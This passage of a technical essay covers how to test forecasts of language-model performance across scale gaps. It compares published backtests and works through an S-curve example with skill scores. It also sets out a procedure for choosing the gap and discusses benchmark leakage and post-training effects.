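| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 | 0.08 nats |

On these assumptions, the guess alone would meet the 0.1-nat standard on CommonsenseQA and nearly meet it on CoLA. The MMLU and GSM8K forecasts are better evidence that fine-tuning adds information, but the method did not always work on those tasks either. On MMLU it failed when the largest visible model had used less than about 10²² FLOP, and on GSM8K one forecast narrowly failed between two that succeeded.

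Snell and colleagues also made a forecast that nobody has been able to check. All three Llama 2 models, the largest of which has 70 billion parameters, scored close to zero on APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. Their method predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, if Meta trained a larger model on the same data.

The method uses knowledge that a trend fit lacks, so it could reasonably count as an informed forecast. But the researchers say they don't know why fine-tuning moves the starting point. It might speed up a change that larger models go through anyway, or bring out an ability that the small model already has. Someone could therefore apply the formula successfully without understanding the behaviour. If a tester allows fine-tuning, this method belongs in the baseline.

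### Forecasts of undesirable behaviour

Reversals and sudden gains would matter most for behaviour such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) collects published trends for several such risks. For many of them, studies find trends in opposite directions, and most studies compare only two to five model sizes, too few to fit a forecast on some and test it on the rest.

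Canale did run one check on a held-out size, though it tested a forecast of the compute needed to correct a weakness rather than of the behaviour itself. The data came from Pythia models that other researchers had trained to classify text and then to resist attacks designed to fool them. The compute needed to reduce the attacks' success rate to 10% grew as the number of parameters to the power 0.60. When Canale left the largest model out of the fit, the compute that model needed fell within the predicted 95% interval. But the next-largest model is about half the size, and the compute needed varied so much between runs that the interval must extend at least threefold in each direction. The fitted trend implies that doubling the size raises the compute needed by a factor of only 1.5, so a forecast of no change would probably have passed too.

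## Comparing the cases and choosing a gap

The table lists the main forecasts in order of scale gap. Their errors are in different units, so they can't be ranked from best to worst.

| Case | Scale gap | Visible range | Quantity forecast | Error | Baseline reported? | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA (Snell and colleagues) | Up to 4.3 | Versions of one model | Loss at which an ability begins | Within 0.1 nats at best | No | Backtest |
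| Apple (Krajewski and colleagues) | Up to 6.7 | 2,000 | Accuracy on 12 benchmarks | 2.0 points | Yes, rival curves | Backtest |
| PaLM (scores from Wei and colleagues) | 8.7 | About 8 | Accuracy on six U-shaped tasks | 21.5 points | The forecast is a straight line | Backtest |
| BIG-Bench (Owen) | 10 | Varied | Average benchmark scores | 6 points | For single tasks only | Backtest |
| OLMo-3-7B (Patel and colleagues) | 18 | Early part of one run | Accuracy on ten benchmarks | 2.4 points | Yes, two older methods | Backtest |
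| Ai2's ladder (Bhagia and colleagues) | 80 and 190 | About 470 | Accuracy on eight tasks | Under 2 points on four, 6.9 on the rest | Variants of the method | Backtest |
| Pythia (Schaeffer and colleagues) | 100 | About 1,000 | Log pass rate in mathematics | About 10% of the logarithm | Yes, rival formulas | Backtest |
| Delphi (Marin) | 300 | 100 | Loss | 0.2% | Later, by others | Preregistered |
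| Delphi (van Adrichem and colleagues) | 1,000 | 33 | Accuracy on GSM8K | 3 points with hints, 13 without | Yes | Backtest |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | At least 1,000 | About 1,000 | Log pass rate on 23 coding problems | Not published | No | In advance, by OpenAI's account |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 3,800 for answer loss, 50 for accuracy | 1,700 | Accuracy on ARC Challenge | Not published | No | Not stated |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | At least 10,000 | About a million | Loss on code | Not published | No | Early in training, by OpenAI's account |

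The errors do not grow steadily down the table. The largest average miss came at a gap of 8.7, while Marin's loss forecast was nearly perfect across a gap about 35 times wider. Accuracy depended more on what the forecasters had to predict, and on whether the visible models had begun to show that behaviour, than on the size of the gap. Across the cases, loss is the easiest quantity to forecast, but the limit on task forecasts varies from a gap of under tenfold to one of a thousandfold or more.

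The evidence is weakest for the widest gaps. OpenAI and Meta reported no error figures for their three forecasts, and developers may never publish failed forecasts, so the table probably makes wide gaps look easier to forecast across than they are.

Most of these cases also test only one method, or a few versions of it. An accurate forecast shows that forecasting across the gap is possible, but not that a forecaster with less understanding would have failed. Testing that requires scoring rival forecasters on the same target, preferably at several gaps.

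### Rival forecasters on the same targets

No published contest appears to have had several forecasters predict a larger held-out model at several gaps. The comparison by van Adrichem and colleagues comes closest. They ran their best hinted method on Delphi with nine cut-offs for the visible models. Its error peaked at 6.6 points, at a gap of about 3,300, and the forecast stabilised once the gap was about 500 or less. The standard curve did much worse even at a tenfold gap, so on this benchmark the two methods were easy to tell apart at both ends of a wide range of gaps. But the same team designed one of the methods and ran both, so this is weaker evidence than a contest between independent forecasters would be.

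*Meta Models* compares five ways of forecasting the loss of Delphi's seven held-out runs, with average errors between 0.009 and 0.204 nats. It gives the error at each gap only for the best method. Six of the seven runs are at the two narrower gaps, so the averages are weak evidence of which method would be most accurate at the 333-fold gap.

A small gap can reveal that a formula forecasts poorly. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) fits several formulas to 400 training runs and tests them on seven runs with 1.7 to 5.4 times as much compute. The standard Chinchilla formula did substantially worse than two newer ones. The newer two did about equally well, so a test at this gap could not show which of them forecasts better.

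*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest contest, which took place within single training runs. The researchers showed 11 language models and 8 other forecasters the first 20% of a run and asked them to predict the rest. The language models also saw the run's settings, description and code. On 100 of the questions, the researchers varied how much of the run was visible. With 20% visible, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had skill scores of 0.61 to 0.62, against 0.48 for LC-PFN, a neural network that extends learning curves. With 10% visible, the two language models scored 0.51 to 0.54 and LC-PFN scored 0.18. Widening the gap from fivefold to tenfold therefore more than doubled their lead over LC-PFN.

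This is the best direct evidence that a wider gap can reveal differences between forecasters, but it may not carry over to larger models. The beginning and end of a run come from the same model, and part of LC-PFN's trouble could come from the warm-up at the start of training, when the curve is a poor guide to what follows.

Zhao and colleagues also found a way to separate forecasters without widening the gap. They trained 72 small models, half of them with a code change that froze part of the model after the visible portion of the run, so the visible curves showed no trace of the change. Given a description of it, both language models correctly predicted which of two runs would end with the lower loss in all 36 pairs. Picking the run that was ahead at the time was right in 46% of pairs. GPT-5.6 Sol predicted that the change would raise the loss by 0.098 nats, and the measured increase was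 0.116. A tester could use a similar method across scale by giving the target model one documented difference from the visible models and asking forecasters what effect it will have.

### A worked example

Suppose accuracy on a four-option test follows

Accuracy = 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + e^(−2(x − 24)))

where x is the base-10 logarithm of training compute. Models start at the chance floor of 25%, are halfway up the climb at 10²⁴ FLOP, and approach 100%. The target has 10²⁵ FLOP and scores 91.1%. The trend fit is a straight line through the two largest visible models, which are always one order of magnitude apart:

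| Scale gap, in orders of magnitude | Score of the largest visible model | Line's forecast for the target | Error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.5% | 91.1% | 0.0 |
| 2 | 33.9% | 49.1% | 41.9 |
| 3 | 26.3% | 29.8% | 61.2 |
| 4 | 25.2% | 25.8% | 65.2 |

The perfect forecast at the tenfold gap is a coincidence, because an S-curve is symmetrical about its midpoint and the largest visible model happens to be exactly there. At a fourfold gap, the same method would forecast 97.4%, which is 6.3 points too high, even though the target is closer. A tester who tried only the tenfold gap would wrongly conclude that the line works.

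At a gap of two orders of magnitude, a forecaster could do much better with a more suitable curve, but sampling error makes its forecast unreliable. If the scores were exact, an S-curve with a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 100% would pass through both visible models and forecast 91.1%. The smaller model, at x = 22, is only 1.3 points above chance, and the standard error of a score on 1,000 questions is about 1.4 points. If that model scores one standard error too high, the S-curve's forecast drops to 72%. If it scores one standard error too low, its score falls below chance and the S-curve can't be fitted at all. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the model's distance from chance would take over 100,000 questions.

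The baseline should therefore include the S-curve, but an informed forecaster still has room to improve on it. Useful information might include the probabilities the models assign to each option, their scores on the separate skills that the task combines, or results from a related task on which scores start to rise at a smaller scale.

At three orders of magnitude, x = 22 is the largest visible model and the other is even closer to chance. Their scores contain almost no information about the target, so the forecaster has to find it elsewhere. Van Adrichem and colleagues proved a useful result about which extra measurements can help. Write a for a model's ordinary accuracy and H for the amount of help it receives. If accuracy with help is

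Accuracy with help = g(H, a)

with the same function g for every model, then no forecaster can gain anything from the helped scores, because anyone could have calculated them from the ordinary ones. For example, suppose the tester replaces the model's answer with the correct one in a share H of cases. Accuracy becomes H + (1 − H)a, which rises smoothly with H but is identical for any two models with the same a. The researchers tried this and it forecast very badly. A measurement has to distinguish between models whose ordinary scores are equal. Testers can check this on the visible models before relying on it.

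### Using skill scores

At the first gap in the example, the trend fit's error is zero, so the skill score (one minus the forecaster's error divided by the trend fit's) is undefined. Noise in real scores makes the division possible but not much more useful. With 1,000 questions per model, the trend fit's forecast has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so its error might be 0.5 points or 5 points by luck. A forecaster who misses by 2 points would have a skill score of −3 if the trend fit missed by 0.5 points and 0.6 if it missed by 5.

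Wide gaps have the opposite problem. The trend fit does so badly that almost anyone can beat it. Someone who knows nothing about the task could guess 62.5%, halfway between chance and a perfect score. That guess misses by 28.6 points, which gives a skill score of 0.32 at two orders of magnitude and 0.53 at three. The score rises only because the baseline gets worse. The tester should therefore consider simple guesses as well as trend fits for the baseline, and choose the best one for each gap before the contest.

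The choice of baseline matters in published results too. Zhao and colleagues measured skill against repeating the last value seen. On the loss curves of pretraining runs, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.70 and LC-PFN 0.66. Claude's skill measured against LC-PFN is only about 0.12, and the difference between the two could be due to chance. On the noisier reward curves from reinforcement learning, where models train on rewards for good outputs, Claude scored 0.43 and the best curve fitter 0.13, so Claude's skill measured against the curve fitter is about 0.34. The language model's advantage over a trend fit was much larger on reward curves, even though its published score was lower there.

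Zhao and colleagues average skill across behaviours by taking the geometric mean of the ratios of forecaster error to baseline error and subtracting it from one. In their example, the forecaster's error is a quarter of the baseline's on one run and 1.5 times the baseline's on another, which gives a skill of 0.39. Adding up the errors before dividing gives 0.125, because the second run has larger errors. The geometric mean makes sense when runs use different units, such as loss and reward, but it is sensitive to baseline errors near zero. A single ratio of 20 cancels out about four behaviours on which the forecaster halved the baseline's error. The researchers excluded 17 of their 150 reinforcement-learning runs because the logged value never changed after the visible part, which made the baseline error zero.

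For task scores, which are all percentages, adding up the errors first is safer. The tester should also publish the difference in percentage points between the forecaster's error and the baseline's, which may be the only usable number when the scale gap is small.

### A procedure for choosing the gap

The tester first needs a family of existing models that includes some larger ones to serve as practice targets, and then goes through these steps:

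1. Backtest several trend fits at several gaps, with the same number and spread of visible models each time. Keep the ones that predict the hidden models best.
2. Find the gap at which the best trend fit starts to miss by clearly more than the noise in the scores.
3. Run at least one informed method at the same gaps and find where it also fails.
4. Between those two points, choose the gap with the largest difference between the two errors, relative to the uncertainty in that difference.
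5. Check the choice on a practice target that played no part in steps 1 to 4, then fix the gap and the baseline before anyone sees the real target's results.

The first step follows *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai, 2022), which argues for judging scaling curves by their errors at larger scales rather than by how closely they fit the data. The paper was released with 90 tasks for such comparisons. The last step is necessary because when a gap is chosen for its large difference, some of that difference tends to be due to luck.

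In the next table, the trend fit's errors come from the worked example, and the other numbers are invented:

| Scale gap, in orders of magnitude | Trend fit's error | Informed method's error | Difference | Uncertainty in the difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 4 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 42 | 10 | 32 | 6 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 61 | 40 | 21 | 9 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 65 | 64 | 1 | 9 | 0.1 |

Two orders of magnitude is the best gap here, but that depends on the baseline. If the tester replaces the line with an S-curve that misses by only 20 points at two orders, the difference there shrinks to 10 points and the ratio to 1.7. If the S-curve is also no better than the line at three orders, three orders becomes the better choice. A stronger baseline will often make the best gap larger, so a tester should settle the baseline before comparing gaps.

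Step 3 responds to Chan's warning that limits on forecasters must not make accurate predictions impossible. If the informed method fails wherever the trend fit fails, no gap will work. The tester then needs a different behaviour, better measurements of the small models, or a target nearer to the point where the behaviour begins. But one method's failure doesn't prove that every method would fail, so it is worth trying more than one.

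If anyone can run the informed method, it belongs in the baseline. But entrants will then need still more information to beat it, and the tester no longer knows whether such information exists. Keeping the method private until the contest ends only partly solves this problem, because an entrant may know of the same method.

One target is enough to score several gaps. Entrants first see only the smallest models and submit a forecast, then submit a new one each time they are shown the next largest model. This takes no extra training compute and shows at which gap each forecaster starts to beat the baseline. Each stage adds visible models as well as narrowing the gap, so the baseline has to be refitted every time. Chan suggests that developers start with internal, low-stakes tests, in which they can vary the time, information and compute that forecasters get. They could easily vary the gap too.

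### Many behaviours on one target

Forecast errors on one model tend to be correlated, so testing forecasts of 20 behaviours on it is closer to running a few independent tests than 20.

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, 2024) found that the benchmark scores of about 100 public models depend on a few underlying capabilities. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) reports that a single component accounted for about 80% of the variation in those scores. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that three components explained about 95% of the variation in its own, larger collection, and that only the first rose clearly with compute.

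Correlated scores don't have to mean equally correlated forecast errors, since a good forecast removes the part that everyone expected. Even a modest correlation matters, however. If n behaviours have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 20 behaviours and a correlation of 0.3, that is 3.0. With 100 behaviours it is only 3.3, so adding questions soon stops helping. Three unrelated targets with 20 behaviours each would be worth about 9.

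Targets can also be related. When Zhao and colleagues calculated uncertainty for their loss curves, they grouped all runs that had branched off or resumed from one another. A tester with several targets should likewise group models that share training history, and estimate ρ from the backtests.

Tasks on which scores fall with scale help here too, because a forecaster can't get them right just by expecting a stronger target. Questions that compare tasks, such as which of two will improve more, also help because an error about the target's overall strength partly cancels out.

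### Matching the gap to a decision

The procedure above is for finding the gap that best separates forecasters. A developer or regulator may instead want to know whether forecasts are good enough for a particular decision, such as whether to train the next model. The natural gap is then the step in scale from the current model to the next. Marin's step from its 10²³-FLOP model to the 535-billion-parameter one was about 25-fold, and the step from the largest Llama 2 model to the largest Llama 3 was about 50-fold. A forecaster's record on gaps a hundred times smaller or larger is only indirect evidence of how well they would forecast across such a step.

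Some decisions involve much smaller steps. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, called for new evaluations at every doubling of effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from the same year, set the interval at a fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from 2024, aimed for sixfold. All three companies have since revised their policies, so these intervals may no longer apply. Each is less than one order of magnitude, and trend fits forecast most ordinary benchmarks well over that distance.

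A matched gap might therefore show only that everyone forecasts well. That is good news for the decision, because the developer can rely on the trend fit without deeper understanding. But on some of the PaLM tasks the direction of change reversed within a step of this kind, so a matched test should include behaviours that could reverse or appear suddenly. If it contains only benchmarks that have always improved smoothly, a good record on it would be little evidence that forecasters can predict the cases that matter most.

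The two aims also call for different scores. For a decision, the size of the error matters whether or not anyone could have done better, and its direction may matter too. Chan points out that underestimating a dangerous capability can be worse than overestimating it, because the developer may release a harmful model. But if a regulator penalises only underestimates, forecasters will learn to predict high. Chan suggests also grading the reasoning behind each forecast, and penalising people who overestimate consistently across several tests. For a test of understanding, a score that penalises overestimates and underestimates equally is simpler and gives forecasters no reason to bias their predictions.

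A tester who can test only one gap should choose it to suit the purpose of the test. Someone deciding whether to approve a tenfold increase in scale should test at a tenfold gap, even if the baseline is hard to beat at that gap. A researcher comparing forecasters' understanding should use the gap that best separates the forecasters. If the forecasts are made in stages, the tester can often include both gaps.

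### Post-training and better recipes

Training compute is an incomplete measure of the distance between two models. The figure usually covers only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions or reason through problems, can change its scores a great deal with little extra compute. Developers also find better training methods, which produce better models with the same compute.

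Zhang and colleagues measured how much this matters, using about 5,000 existing models and more than 2,000 that they evaluated themselves. For each level of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of post-trained models exceed. They fitted this boundary to models from one period and tested it on models from the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models under the boundary stayed within 2 percentage points of the expected 98%. On a set of hard mathematics problems, more new models than expected scored above the boundary, and it kept rising.

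Among models with 13 billion parameters, the attainable score in mathematics rose from 3% at the start of the period to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, it rose from 15% to 52%. These figures hold the number of parameters fixed, not compute, so some of the improvement comes from training on more text. Still, a curve fitted to old models could badly underestimate a new one on mathematics, even at a scale gap of one.

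Release dates can capture some of what compute leaves out. Pimpale and colleagues backtested six forecasting methods on 38 models, fitting each method to older models and testing it on the best of the newer ones. The most accurate method used release date to predict a measure of general ability, then used that measure to predict the benchmark score. Its typical error was 8.2 points, compared with 10.5 when compute replaced release date. Predicting scores directly gave a typical error of 11.9 points from compute and 12.5 from release date. These differences are uncertain because few of the newer models counted as the best of their time. The compute figures also left out post-training and the compute that models use while answering.

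A shared recipe should therefore include the same post-training, unless the tester tests all the models before that stage. If the target needs a new recipe, the tester can estimate the recipe's advantage from small models and report an effective gap as well as the raw one. For example, if the target has ten times the compute of the largest visible model and its new recipe is equivalent to a threefold increase in compute, the effective gap is about 30-fold, or 1.5 orders of magnitude instead of 1. A single multiplier won't suit every behaviour, as the difference between mathematics and MMLU-Pro shows, so the tester should tell forecasters what changed in the recipe as well as the size of its estimated advantage.

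### Public results that give away the answer

If the target model is already public, its benchmark scores probably are too. A forecaster may then be able to look up the answer or something close to it, and a language model used as a forecaster may have memorised it. The best protection is to use an unreleased target. Otherwise the tester can write new questions and keep them private, although forecasters can still estimate roughly how strong the target is from its scores on similar public tests.

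Results from close relatives of the target can leak nearly as much. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol the complete curves of three past runs with similar settings. The curves cut its error by 42% when they came from other experiments, and by 81% when they could come from the target's own set of experiments, whose runs differed only in settings such as the learning rate. A forecasting network trained on past runs had a skill of 0.79 when its training data included the target's own set and 0.28 when it did not. In a contest, an entrant with private results from a sister model could look far more insightful than the others. Entrants should declare such results along with the other models they use, and the tester should either share the results with everyone or score those entrants separately.

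Informed methods also need to be checked for leaks. Van Adrichem and colleagues gave models hints on competition mathematics, taken from worked solutions with the final answer removed. They searched 600 of these solutions for the answer and found it in 19, though only 4 of those gave it away. When they needed a stronger model to guide the others and no suitable model outside the family was available, they used the second-largest model in the family, because using the target model would have leaked its accuracy into the forecast.

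The target may also have seen the benchmark's questions in training, which can raise its score for reasons that no scaling trend would predict. Zhang and colleagues tested for this by comparing two mathematics benchmarks, MATH-500 and the 2025 AIME competition:

logit(AIME score) = α + β × logit(MATH-500 score) + γ × (1 if the model came out after the AIME questions, otherwise 0)

The logit of a score s is log(s / (1 − s)), which turns an S-curve into a straight line. A positive γ means that newer models do better on AIME than their MATH-500 scores would suggest, as they might if they had trained on AIME questions. Across 90 models, γ was positive but could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.15). The comparison can miss contamination that affects both benchmarks, and it needs many models, so it cannot rule out contamination in a single target. To check one target, a tester can write new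 questions of the same type and difficulty and compare the target's scores on the old and new sets before grading any forecasts.
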